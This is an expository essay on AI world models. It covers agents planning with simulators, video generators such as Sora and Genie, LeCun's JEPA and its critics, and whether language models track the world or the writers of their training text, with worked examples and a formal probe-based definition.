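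With the option, average success fell for six of the nine agents, stayed the same for one, and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Llama-4-Maverick consulted the copy in 99.6 percent of cases, and its success rate fell from 35 to 27 percent. GPT-5 used it in 21 percent of cases, and its success rate rose from 47 to 48 percent. GPT-5's largest gain was on the frozen lake, from 77 to 89 percent, but the published usage rates imply only 64 trials there, so the gain is about eight successes. Forcing the agents to simulate lowered the average on every task.

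Qian and colleagues found that agents often planned repeatedly without making progress. Agents that called the simulator more often had lower success rates, though this may be partly because harder cases prompt more calls. The agents had instructions and examples in their prompts but no training in using a simulator, and newer agents may do better. Dreamer's policy, by contrast, learned to act by practising in its model.

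These results complicate the popular practice of judging world models by their usefulness to agents. *Agentic World Modeling* defines a model's value by the quality of the decisions it enables, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly judges a model's error by its effect on planning, not by its statistical fit. This standard works for Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom simulation, which could not keep track of the exact number of monsters but trained a controller that beat the game. Yet Llama-4-Maverick did worse with an exact copy of the environment than with no model, so the same standard would rate a perfectly accurate model as worse than none.

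The standard only works if the same planner is given the learned model and then the real environment, so that the comparison measures how much worse its decisions are with the learned model. A drop from 2,086 in the dream to 193 in the game instead measures how much the model overestimated the controller's performance. That drop can expose a bad model even when there is no perfect simulator to compare it with.

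## Claims about video simulators and predictors of abstract states

Dreamer learned its transition model so that an agent could earn rewards. Two other research programmes also call their networks world models, but they train them mostly on existing video, with no rewards and often no record of actions. Video simulators predict the next images. Abstract predictors, which Yann LeCun advocates, predict a summary of the next state without generating an image of it. Both programmes hold that prediction can teach a network how the world works, but they disagree about whether the network should have to predict everything a camera records.

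### How a video simulator learns

OpenAI's Sora, which turns a written description into a video, popularized the claim that video generators can simulate the world in early 2024. According to *A Survey* (2025), a review of simulators for robots, OpenAI titled its technical report "Video Generation Models as World Simulators" and stressed that such models might be used to simulate the physical world.

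Most video generators of this kind are diffusion models. To train one, researchers take a clip, usually compressed into a smaller grid of numbers, and add random noise to it. The network receives the noisy clip, the noise level and a description of the scene, and estimates the noise. The loss is the average squared difference between that estimate and the added noise. To make a new video, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time until a clip remains. If researchers leave the opening frames free of noise during training, the network learns to continue a video from them.

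This loss rewards videos that are likely given the description or the opening frames. It has no term for gravity or for solid objects staying solid. A network can lower its loss by learning how things move, but also by learning what scenes usually look like, and most of the pixels depend on appearance. For example, a ball 10 pixels wide and 10 high covers about 0.15 percent of a 256 × 256 frame, so a network that left it out would still get nearly all of the frame right.

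A prompt can also supply the outcome that a video model appears to predict. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that when a generated apple falls, it may be unclear whether the model captured the scene's dynamics or only followed a prompt that mentioned falling. The paper notes that video generators lack the explicit state component found in models like Dreamer.

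Google DeepMind's Genie (2024) lets a user act inside the video. Training such a simulator normally requires a record of which button the player pressed before each frame, and internet videos don't include one. In Genie, one network therefore learns to describe the change between successive frames with one of a few codes, and another learns to rebuild the later frame from the earlier frames and the code. Because there are so few codes, each comes to stand for a common kind of change, such as a jump or a step to the left. The simulator then learns to predict the next frame from past frames and a code, and a user plays by choosing codes.

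Genie 2, which generates three-dimensional scenes, followed in December 2024, and Genie 3 in August 2025. The encyclopedia article *World model (artificial intelligence)* describes Genie 3 as turning text into worlds that a user can explore in real time at 24 frames per second. Its scenes stay visually consistent for several minutes. In January 2026, DeepMind opened a version called Project Genie to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan.

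### How an abstract predictor learns

LeCun set out the rival design in a 2022 position paper. According to *World Models*, he argued that the world model should fill in missing information about the present and predict plausible future states for sequences of imagined actions. He proposed training it as a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA).

An encoder *h* turns the present observation *o* into a list of numbers *h*(*o*), called an embedding. A predictor *f* takes this embedding and an action *a*, and outputs a guess at the embedding of the next moment. When the next observation *o′* arrives, an encoder turns it into an embedding too. The loss is the distance between the guess and the actual embedding:

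‖*h*(*o′*) − *f*(*h*(*o*), *a*)‖

As in MuZero, no part of the network has to generate *o′*. The encoder can leave out details such as leaves fluttering behind a moving car, and the loss doesn't penalize the network for failing to predict them. When the video has no recorded actions, researchers hide parts of each clip and train the predictor to predict the embeddings of the hidden parts from the visible ones.

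The freedom to leave things out also permits a useless solution. If the encoder outputs 0 for every image, the predictor can output 0 too and reach the lowest possible loss, 0. Researchers call this collapse. A pixel predictor cannot collapse in the same way because its targets come from the camera, whereas a JEPA's targets come from its own encoder.

The V-JEPA models, which learn from video, guard against collapse by computing the targets with a second copy of the encoder. The copy's parameters are a slow-moving average of the main encoder's and aren't updated directly by the loss. Other designs add a penalty to the loss when the embeddings vary too little from one example to another. LeWorldModel, which appeared in March 2026, reportedly trains stably from raw pixels with only two loss terms.

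Suppose the network in the four-room example sees a photograph of the room at each step and embeds it as a single number. The prediction loss is zero if the encoder gives rooms A to D the numbers 0 to 3 and the predictor adds 1 for R and subtracts 1 for L. It is also zero if the encoder gives every photograph a 0 and the predictor always outputs 0. A variance penalty on any standard deviation below 1 applies to the constant embedding, whose standard deviation is 0, but not to the room numbers, whose standard deviation is about 1.1 if each room appears equally often.

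If the photographs also include a lamp that is red throughout half of the walks and blue throughout the rest, an encoder that outputs −1 for red and 1 for blue makes perfect predictions, because the lamp never changes during a walk. The output's standard deviation is 1, so the encoder avoids the penalty, yet the output contains no information about the room. Longer embeddings, with a further penalty for numbers that duplicate one another, push the encoder to record more, but the loss doesn't require it to record anything about the room.

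Meta trained V-JEPA 2, which it released in 2025, mostly on video without actions. According to the model's abstract, which Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes, Meta's researchers started with more than a million hours of internet video. They then trained a version that takes actions, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot video, and ran it on robot arms. This version plans by trying out action sequences in the predictor and looking for one whose predicted embedding is closest to that of a picture of the goal. With the lamp encoder, every plan would look equally good, because every room in a walk has the same embedding.

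### Pixels against embeddings

When Sora appeared, LeCun called pixel-level prediction "a terrible idea" for training a world model meant for recognition or planning, as The Decoder reported. Like Ha and Schmidhuber, he worries about irrelevant detail, such as the exact texture of a carpet, and he adds that much of what a camera records is unpredictable. A network that has to predict these details uses capacity on them, and its loss may improve because it predicts the carpet's texture better, even if it predicts a ball's path no better than before.

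*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, agrees that exact reconstruction should not be the goal, but defends reconstruction as a way to find out what a compressed representation has failed to preserve. In the lamp example, someone who trained a second network to reconstruct the photograph from the embedding would see at once that the room was missing. A low JEPA loss would not reveal this, because it measures the predictor's output against a target that the encoder itself produces. According to the paper, only testing can settle how much reconstruction matters.

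In *Critiques of World Models*, Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025) dispute five claims that they attribute to LeCun's school. They include the claims that the state should consist of continuous embeddings instead of discrete tokens, and that training a network to reconstruct data is intractable and forces it to predict irrelevant details. Xing and colleagues call the JEPA design elegant, but wrote in July 2025 that researchers had demonstrated it mostly in toy environments with simple action spaces. They saw V-JEPA 2's work with robot arms as a step forward, but thought it unclear whether the approach could extend to tasks like making breakfast.

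Their own proposal, called PAN, also predicts an internal state, but its loss depends on how well the model generates the actual next observation. If the encoder discarded the room, the loss would rise whenever the next photograph showed it. But the network would again have to predict the carpet, which LeCun wants to avoid.

Xing and colleagues also rule out the video generators Sora and Google's Veo, because these produce fixed sequences that do not branch when someone chooses a different action. They argue that a world model is fundamentally a sandbox for thought experiments. LeCun's definition is almost the same. In an April 2026 talk reported by Brown University (2026), he described what amounts to a transition model for imagined actions. The two sides therefore mean nearly the same thing by "world model" and disagree about which training method produces a good one, so experiments could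 settle their dispute.

### Do video models learn laws or copy cases?

Defenders of video simulators need evidence that predicting images teaches a network how things move. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tested this with a two-dimensional simulator in which simple shapes move, collide and fall according to known laws. They trained diffusion models on up to three million simulated videos, then had them continue new ones from the first few frames.

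Within the range of the training data, the models' accuracy came close to the limit of what could be measured. For a ball moving at constant speed, the project page for *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?* reports that the error in the ball's speed fell from 0.022 for a small model trained on 30,000 videos to 0.012 for a larger one trained on three million. Measuring the speed from the simulator's own videos gave an error of 0.010.

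Outside that range, more data and larger models did not help. In one test, the training balls had speeds from 1.0 to 1.25 or from 3.75 to 4.0. When the opening frames showed a ball at an intermediate speed, the generated ball tended to drift away from that speed, although the only law involved is that a ball left alone keeps its speed. When the gap between the two ranges was narrower, the model was right about most intermediate speeds. It also predicted collisions well for new combinations of speeds between familiar ones, but made large errors beyond the edges of the training data.

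Further tests suggest that the models imitated the most similar training video. Kang and colleagues trained a model on fast balls and then gave it slow ones, which sped up in the videos it generated. When the training videos included balls moving in both directions, a slow ball sometimes reversed direction. A model trained on red balls and blue squares changed a blue ball into a blue square as soon as the opening frames ended. From many such pairings, they concluded that the models match new cases to training videos by colour first, then by size, speed and shape.

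The models did better at combining familiar parts. In a more complex simulator, each scene contained a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 possible combinations. Human judges checked the videos generated for ten combinations that were not in the training data. A model trained on 6 combinations produced abnormal videos 67 percent of the time, and the same design trained on 60 combinations did so 10 percent of the time. More varied training data therefore greatly reduced the errors, and commercial generators are trained on far more varied data. But no dataset can include every speed, so the failures outside the training range are stronger evidence against a learned law than the failures on new combinations.

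They also found that the models produced plausible but wrong outcomes in some scenes where a difference of about one pixel decides whether a ball fits through a gap or gets stuck. This is a problem for both programmes, because predicting embeddings would not recover the deciding information either if the video doesn't contain it.

*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) gives a less negative answer. In its controlled experiment, an object swings from a support. The researchers shake the support, so the force reaches the object only through it, and they measure the object's position in millimetres. They add no physics term to the loss, and count a law as learned if the predicted response obeys it in cases the model has not seen. Most of the motion is a small, nearly linear swing, which a model could predict well without learning anything more complicated. The model still learned the nonlinear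 part, which accounted for only 0.74 percent of the squared displacement in training.

That result counts against the strong form of LeCun's argument, because ordinary generative training learned a regularity that contributed very little to the motion. It does not show that such training is efficient, or that an embedding predictor would have done worse. The same model failed to swing the object when it started from a single frame, possibly because a still picture doesn't show how fast something is moving. Kang and colleagues' main tests gave their models three opening frames, which do show speed.

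Released generators are harder to test because many of their videos are unusable. *PhysWeep* (2026) examines whether such generators fall back on familiar cases when a user asks for physical values outside the usual range. In 110 attempts to generate pendulums outside that range with LTX-Video, an openly available generator, only one clip passed the paper's checks. A single clip cannot show whether the generator fell back on a familiar swing or has learned a law that it follows badly.

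All of these tests judge only the generated videos, but two other 2026 studies looked inside the models. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found a readable signal of physical plausibility in the internal states of video diffusion models, even for physical laws that their videos broke. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) found that simple linear functions could read speed, direction, momentum and gravity from three open video models. The pattern that encodes this information could also be used to steer the motion in generated videos. But the study concludes that a decodable state isn't enough for physically consistent video, and leaves open whether the laws linking such states hold inside the models. The taxi network may likewise hold a good map internally but give bad directions.

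### What the definitions let in

Gu (2026), in slides for a Stanford course, quotes the computer scientist Jitendra Malik's complaint that control theorists have had a good term, "dynamics model", since 1960. Malik thinks the newer name, "world model", has caused much of the confusion. *A Step Toward World Models* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of robot manipulation, sets out the competing uses of the term and declines to choose among them. NVIDIA, for example, defines world models as systems that learn an environment's dynamics from several kinds of data and generate videos, while other groups reserve the term for video models that respond to actions.

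World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) sorts systems by what they produce. Renderers output pixels, simulators output state changes, and planners output actions. The *Definition and Roadmap* objects that this scheme classifies outputs rather than the model behind them, since a single internal model could support all three.

*OpenWorldLib* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) excludes text-to-video generation from world models because it lacks complex perceptual input. It also excludes web search, code generation and most avatar videos. *WorldFoundry* (Tian, Hou and colleagues, 2026) defines a generative world model by whether a lasting internal state connects its actions, predictions and new observations. It holds that realistic pictures are neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of such a state. *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence*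 (2025), by contrast, calls video generators a direct and comprehensive pathway to world models.

| Definition | What a system needs | Must it respond to actions? | Does a text-to-video generator qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, as reported by Brown University | Prediction of the next state from the current one and an imagined action | Yes | No |
| Xing and colleagues | The same, as a probability distribution, for reasoning and acting | Yes | No |
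| Zeng and colleagues | Perception, simulation of actions and long-term memory | Yes | No |
| Tian and colleagues | A lasting state that actions change and new observations correct | Yes | No |
| *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* | Compressed modelling of how physical states change, across all the senses | Not in the definition itself | Not if it handles only text and images |
| *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence* | Comprehensive knowledge, and simulation that follows physical laws | Not mentioned | Yes, if its videos follow the laws |

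Most of these definitions require a response to actions, but that condition is less clear-cut than the table suggests. A video generator that accepts an opening picture and the text "a hand pushes the glass off the table" does predict the result of an action, but it can't accept a different action partway through the video. Genie 3 can, so it meets the requirement. V-JEPA 2 did not meet it after training on a million hours of video, even by LeCun's own definition, and did so only after the robot training. The *Definition and Roadmap* requires all the senses, so none of these systems would qualify if that requirement is read strictly.

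Kang and colleagues' result bears directly on a claim that a video generator simulates physics. Under the definitions that require actions, though, their models would fail even if they predicted motion perfectly, because nobody could intervene in the videos. For an interactive simulator such as Genie 3, a more relevant test would have a player open a door, walk away for longer than the simulator's visual memory lasts, and come back. Tian and colleagues require an action to leave a trace that constrains later predictions, so the simulator would fail if the door were closed, however well it was drawn.

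## Deciding which world is meant: the world itself or the process that produces text

A claim that a language model has a world model can concern either of two worlds. One contains the things people write about, such as streets, dogs and kettles. The other is the text-generating process, which includes the writers of the training text, their beliefs and aims, and the conventions of writing. The two differ because writers decide what to mention and may be wrong about it.

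Training rewards a language model more directly for modeling the process that produces text than for modeling the world itself. The model's loss is lowest when the probability it gives each token matches how often writers use that token next. Suppose 80 percent of sentences beginning "From the Moon, the Great Wall of China is" continue with "visible" and the rest with "invisible". The model then minimizes its loss by giving "visible" a probability of 0.8, even though nobody could see the wall from there.

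Predicting what people write often requires a model of what they describe. Most people who write down a sum give the correct answer, so a network that can add will predict the answers to sums that its training text didn't include. But distinguishing two states of the world doesn't lower a network's loss if people would write the same things equally often in both.

Li and colleagues give an example of a state that belongs to the writer. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found one unit whose activation tracked whether the review was favourable. Li and colleagues count the reviewers and their emotions as part of the world, and describe the unit as a model of the writer's state of mind. It isn't a model of the product. If a customer loves a kettle that will break next week, the review is favourable, and so is the unit's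 reading. (Li and colleagues note that a later paper questioned how much the unit contributes to the network's predictions.)

### The octopus and the coconut catapult

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means, because training text contains only form. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and the communicative intent behind it, which is about something outside language.

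Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. He knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he becomes good at predicting B's replies. One day he cuts the cable and answers A himself. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, he gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to write that about similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help, because he doesn't know which things in the world the words "bear" and "stick" refer to.

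Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give far more sensible answers, which weakens their claim that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies to keep up the pretence. A system that responds sensibly to new messages must have learned some more general pattern, just as a network that handles 100-move strings from the four rooms can't be looking them up.

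The strict argument applies only if a model was trained on text prediction alone. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from tasks in which people label how two sentences relate. Developers of current chatbots train them further on people's ratings of their answers, and often on images too, so the strict argument does not cover them.

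Some philosophers reply that even such a model's words can refer to things. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a version of this reply by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. A person can use a name to refer to somebody they know almost nothing about, because a chain of earlier speakers connects the name to its bearer, and a language model might inherit such chains from its training text. Critics ask whether inheriting them requires an intention to use the word as earlier speakers did. Even if it doesn't, reference alone is no reason to credit the network with a world model, since the words on a printed page about coconuts also refer to coconuts and the page has no world model.

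Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, which text can teach. "Justice", for example, is meaningful although there is no object to point to. Millière and Buckner find it unclear whether statistical relations between words amount to the relations of inference that this theory requires. If they do, a network could learn how the parts of the world relate to each other without being able to refer to any of them.

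### Writers, characters and simulators

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas argues that a language model can infer a writer's beliefs and aims from a passage and use them to predict how it continues. The training text doesn't record these beliefs and aims directly, but they influence what people write. A model trained on writers who contradict one another will have no single coherent set of beliefs, but it can continue a page by one of them in line with that writer's views.

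Andreas therefore disagrees with Bender and Koller about how much evidence of communicative intents text contains. Bender and Koller call it hopeless to reconstruct these intents from form alone, while Andreas thinks models already do so, imperfectly. Experiments can provide evidence on this if both sides accept that a model state that works like an inferred intention counts as one.

The essay "Simulators" (2022), by the pseudonymous writer Janus, separates the language model from the people who seem to speak in its output. Janus compares the model to a simulator, which works something like the laws of physics, and calls the writers and characters it produces simulacra. A simulacrum can have beliefs and goals that the simulator doesn't have. If a model continues a flat-earther's forum post with more flat-earth claims, it has simulated that person well, and its output isn't evidence that it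 lacks information about the shape of the earth.

The simulator view is a good reason not to read too much into one false answer, but it can also make a claim untestable, because a defender could blame every error on the character being simulated. Someone who holds this view and also claims that the network contains a good model of the physical world therefore has to say in advance which prompts should bring that information out, and count errors on those prompts against the claim.

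The blog post *LLMs are world models* makes a broader claim, that written language is a world and as legitimate an object of modelling as the physical one. On this view the text so far is the state, a prompt is an intervention, and the next token leads to the next state. There is no need to dispute this, but it establishes very little. If the state is just the text so far, the input already contains it, so there is no latent state to infer. Even a crude table of word frequencies would count as a world model, though a poor one. The post also claims that a string of words represents a mental state. That state would be latent, but this claim is closer to Andreas's and needs the same kind of evidence.

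### Inferring a hidden state from tokens

Researchers can measure how much a text predictor infers about what lies behind the text if they build the text-generating process themselves. A hidden Markov process has a finite set of hidden states. At each step it emits a token *x* and moves from state *i* to state *j*, with a fixed probability *T*<sup>(*x*)</sup><sub>*ij*</sub>. An observer sees only the tokens and, like the walker who woke up in an unknown room, has a belief state, written here as a row of probabilities *η*, one for each hidden state. After a new token *x*, the belief state becomes

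*η′* = *ηT*<sup>(*x*)</sup> / (*ηT*<sup>(*x*)</sup>**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator adds up the entries above it and the new probabilities sum to 1.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and the tokens A, B and C. At each step the process stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that matches its new state (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85, and each of the other tokens with probability 0.075.

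The observer starts by giving each state a probability of one third. After an A, the belief state is 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. Suppose a B comes next. The observer first allows for a possible move, which gives state 1 a probability of 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.7725 and the others 0.11375 each. The next step is to multiply each of these by the probability that the state would emit a B:

- state 1: 0.7725 × 0.075 ≈ 0.058
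- state 2: 0.11375 × 0.85 ≈ 0.097
- state 3: 0.11375 × 0.075 ≈ 0.009

Dividing by the total, about 0.163, gives the observer a belief state of roughly 0.355, 0.593 and 0.052. The B makes state 2 the most likely, but the earlier A keeps the probability of state 1 above one third.

Each belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. The points that an observer of Mess3 can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the tokens alone, then fitted a linear function from its activations to the correct belief states. The output reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted the function to 20 percent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

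In Mess3, though, the belief state and the next-token probabilities determine each other, so the network might have represented only its own predictions. Shai and colleagues therefore also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that indicates whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the belief states read from the activations closely matched the true distances (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (*R*² = 0.31). The network had kept distinctions that would matter only for later tokens, as a good predictor of the four rooms must do with B and C.

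Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the belief state, and their processes had at most five hidden states. Their result still counts against a strong reading of Bender and Koller, because the network learned about hidden states from tokens alone. But it supports them on another point. If the three states of Mess3 were rain, sun and snow, the network could learn that there are three kinds of weather and how they follow one another, but it could not learn from the tokens which one is wet.

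Infinitely many hidden processes can generate the same tokens. Shai and colleagues expect a network to track the states of the smallest one, since any further detail makes no difference to the text. Finding those states in a network is therefore evidence that it models the process that generates the text. It is evidence of a model of the world only where differences in the world show up in the text.

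### Larger models and processes with parts

A follow-up, *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), concerns how transformers carry out such updates. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six released language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They gave each model prompts of 20,000 letters, each generated by one of 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them newly designed. The models had to work out the process from the prompt.

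The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From then on, a linear function could recover the belief state from the best layer with an *R*² between 0.83 and 0.99. When Balcells and colleagues overwrote the belief state at the last ten letters of the prompt, the models' predictions shifted towards those that fitted the new state. Inserting a random belief state did not move the predictions towards the target.

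These results are less impressive than the *R*² values suggest. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, was typically only about as accurate as a predictor that remembers the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues also chose processes that language models can learn to predict well, and they accept that some other feature of the activations might make the belief state readable. Most importantly, the experiment shows that a language model can track the hidden state of a letter generator producing its text, but not that it does so for people and the things they describe.

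Ordinary text depends on many things at once, including the writer and the scene. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, studied this using tokens that each combined the outputs of five hidden processes with three states each. The network was given 432 different tokens, with nothing to indicate that they had parts. A belief state over every combination of hidden states would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but five separate belief states need only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's activations.

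When Shai and colleagues added noise that made tracking the five processes separately less accurate, the networks still began by doing so, and used more dimensions only later in training. If large language models work the same way, they might hold information about the writer and about the scene in different parts of their activations, and researchers could test for each. This is a conjecture, because the networks were small and the processes were artificial.

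### Where Nora's keys are

Psychologists use stories called false-belief tasks to test whether children understand that other people can be mistaken. In a story of this kind, Nora puts her keys in the drawer and goes out, and Tom moves them to the biscuit tin before she comes home.

| Words so far | Likely next word | What the prediction depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The keys were now in the | tin | Where the keys are |
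| Nora went to look in the | drawer | Where Nora thinks they are |
| "They're still in the," Tom lied, "…" | drawer | What Tom knows and what he wants Nora to think |

A model of the scene that covers only objects needs one location for the keys, which changes when Tom moves them. To predict where Nora will go, it must also represent where she believes the keys are, because that belief is part of the scene and guides what she does. A model of the text needs all this and must also track what the narrator reveals and when. In a detective story, for example, the narrator might not mention the tin until the last page.

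A different text can make the location of the keys irrelevant. Suppose the only text is a letter Nora writes while she is out, asking a friend to fetch her keys from the drawer. The tin has no influence on the letter, so a model could leave it out and still model the letter perfectly, but it would be wrong about the scene.

Millière and Buckner report that the best language models match human performance on tests of this kind, but that small changes to familiar puzzles can make performance drop sharply. A model could answer "drawer" because so many published stories follow this pattern. A simple control is to have Nora watch Tom move the keys, which changes the correct answer to "tin".

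In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Wentao Zhu, Zhining Zhang and Yizhou Wang found that linear functions could read from language models' activations whether a statement was true from the point of view of a character and of an all-knowing observer. Changing those activations altered the models' performance on false-belief tasks. This is better evidence that the models track both the scene and what a character believes about it than a correct answer would be.

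### Cases that separate the two worlds

Most true statements are also common in text, so an accurate answer usually fits both a model of the world and a model of the process that produces text. The informative cases are those where what people usually write differs from what is true.

Popular misconceptions are one such case. For *TruthfulQA* (2021), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a mistaken belief. People answered 94 percent of them truthfully, and the best model answered 58 percent truthfully. The largest models were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if they were better at imitating writers. Developers have since trained chatbots to avoid such errors, so a chatbot's correct answer doesn't show what it learned from predicting text.

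Tests inside the network have a similar difficulty. Millière and Buckner describe a 2024 study in which Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann examined probes that supposedly detect whether a language model's activations represent a statement as true. Probes trained on a set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. They had apparently learned some feature of the text, such as being a simple positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia. This shows that those probes had not found a representation of truth, though the models may still have one.

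Sources that disagree provide another test. In the Great Wall example, suppose the 20 percent who write "invisible" are careful writers, and 60 percent of them use footnotes, compared with 5 percent of the others. If a passage has footnotes, the probability that its writer is careful is 0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.75. The best estimate of the probability of "visible" therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.25, although the facts about the wall and the Moon are the same.

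A language model whose answers shift in this way is tracking the writers it imitates. To support a claim about the wall itself, researchers would need to find an internal state that stays the same whichever writer the model is imitating, and show that the model uses that state when someone asks for the truth.

Human-like reasoning errors in language models are harder to interpret. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found that language models, like people, judge logical arguments less accurately when validity conflicts with believability. A model of human writers would show this bias, but so might a network whose information about the world interferes with its logic.

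People rarely write down obvious facts. Bender and Koller give the example of dogs, whose legs a writer is more likely to count when there are three than when there are four. In *The World of an Octopus*, Cory Paik and colleagues (2021) compared people's judgements of the colours of 521 common objects with the colours that text and language models associate with those objects. The models' answers were closer to the distorted colour associations in text than to people's judgements, and models also trained on images did better. Anyone who claims that a current text-trained model represents the physical world could repeat this test with facts that its training text seldom states.

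## Checking whether the state of the world can be decoded

Once we know which world a claim concerns, the most direct test is to use a probe to try to decode that world's state from the network's activations. Li and colleagues turned this test into a formal definition. They added conditions because a probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned.

### The definition and its two maps

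The definition starts with a world *W*, which can be almost anything that has states. An observation function *α* maps the state of the world to the network's input *X*, and the network computes an output *Y* from *X*. Li and colleagues split the network in two at some layer. The first part, *f*₁, maps the input to that layer's activations, *Z*, and the second part, *f*₂, maps the activations to the output. The world model, *M*, is a simplified description of the world. One function, *φ*, maps the world to *M*, and another, *g*, maps the activations to *M*.

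| Symbol | Role | In the four rooms |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | World | The rooms, the walker and everything else in the building |
| *α* | Observation function | Writing down each move |
| *X* | Input | A string such as RRL |
| *Z* | Activations | The numbers at the chosen layer |
| *Y* | Output | Probabilities for the next move |
| *M* | Model | A room number, from 0 for A to 3 for D |
| *φ* | Map from world to model | Looking up which room the walker is in |
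| *g* | Map from activations to model | A probe |

The activations contain the world model *M* if, for every state *w* of the world,

*φ*(*w*) = *g*(*f*₁(*α*(*w*)))

The function *α* maps the world *W* to the data *X*. The network then maps *X* to *Z* with *f*₁, and *Z* to *Y* with *f*₂. The probe *g* maps *Z* to the model *M*, while *φ* maps *W* directly to *M*. Both routes from *W* to *M*, the direct one and the one through the data and the network, must give the same value. If the walker has gone RRL, it is in B, so *φ* gives 1 and the probe must return 1 too. Networks are rarely perfect, so Li and colleagues accept a good approximation, and they take an approximate match as evidence of a model that explains only part of the network's behaviour.

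Both maps have to come from classes of simple functions that the researcher fixes in advance, or the definition is empty. If any *φ* were allowed, someone could choose *g* to be the sum of the first twelve activations and define *φ*(*w*) as whatever that sum is when the world is in state *w*. The equation would then hold by construction, and every network, even one with random parameters, would contain a world model. *φ* therefore has to be something a person can describe without running the network, such as a room number. Li and colleagues admit that "describable by a person" is a vague class.

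Suppose that *φ* is the room number but *g* can be any computer program. The activations of an untrained network usually preserve enough information to reconstruct its input, so *g* could reconstruct the moves and work out the room itself. Its success therefore wouldn't show that the network had worked out the room. To limit this problem, researchers usually restrict *g* to linear functions, the value of a single activation or a very small network.

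### "Learned" and "emergent" models

Even a linear probe can succeed trivially if the input already contains the state in an easily readable form, and then we learn nothing about the network by finding it in the activations. Li and colleagues therefore count a world model as learned only if no function as simple as *g* can read *M* directly from *X*, and as emergent only if no such function can read *M* from *Y*. The second condition excludes cases like a network trained to label reviews as favourable or unfavourable, which has to represent the reviewer's opinion because that is the answer it must give.

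A network's input can easily contain a world model. If the input counts how often each place name appears near words such as "snow" and "olives", a weighted sum of those counts gives a rough latitude before the network computes anything. Li and colleagues point out that linear summaries of such co-occurrence counts come close to word vectors, the lists of numbers that trained models use to represent words. They also warn that if each place has more counts than there are places, some weighted sum will fit almost any property by accident. The result is interesting only when a few main patterns in the counts are enough to recover the property.

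Their other example is a theorem that the mathematician Floris Takens published in 1980. If a system with an *n*-dimensional state follows fixed rules and an observer records one number at each step, then under mild conditions a window of 2*n* + 1 successive readings corresponds smoothly and one-to-one to the full state. A swinging pendulum has two dimensions, its angle and its speed, so five successive readings of its angle are enough. A network that predicts the next reading might have a faithful copy of the pendulum's state in its activations, but the window of readings was already one. The correspondence need not be linear, however. If a linear probe finds the speed in the activations but not in the raw readings, the network has at least rearranged the information, and the world model counts as learned with respect to linear probes.

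### The rooms in a row and in a ring

In the four rooms, the room number is the number of R moves minus the number of L moves, so RRL gives 2 − 1 = 1, which is room B. A linear probe on the moves alone can compute this by adding 1 for every R and subtracting 1 for every L. Finding the room with a linear probe on the activations therefore isn't evidence that the network has learned to track the room, though it may have.

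The model does pass the other condition, because the correct predictions in B and C are the same.

Now suppose the two ends are joined, so that going right from D leads to A and going left from A leads to D. Every move is then legal everywhere, so predicting a coin-tossing walker's moves would not require tracking the room. Suppose also that the walker can end the walk only in A, and that an end marker then appears in the string. To predict the marker, the network has to track whether the walker is in A. The room number is now the remainder when the number of R moves minus the number of L moves is divided by 4. RRRRR gives 5, with a remainder of 1, so the walker is in B.

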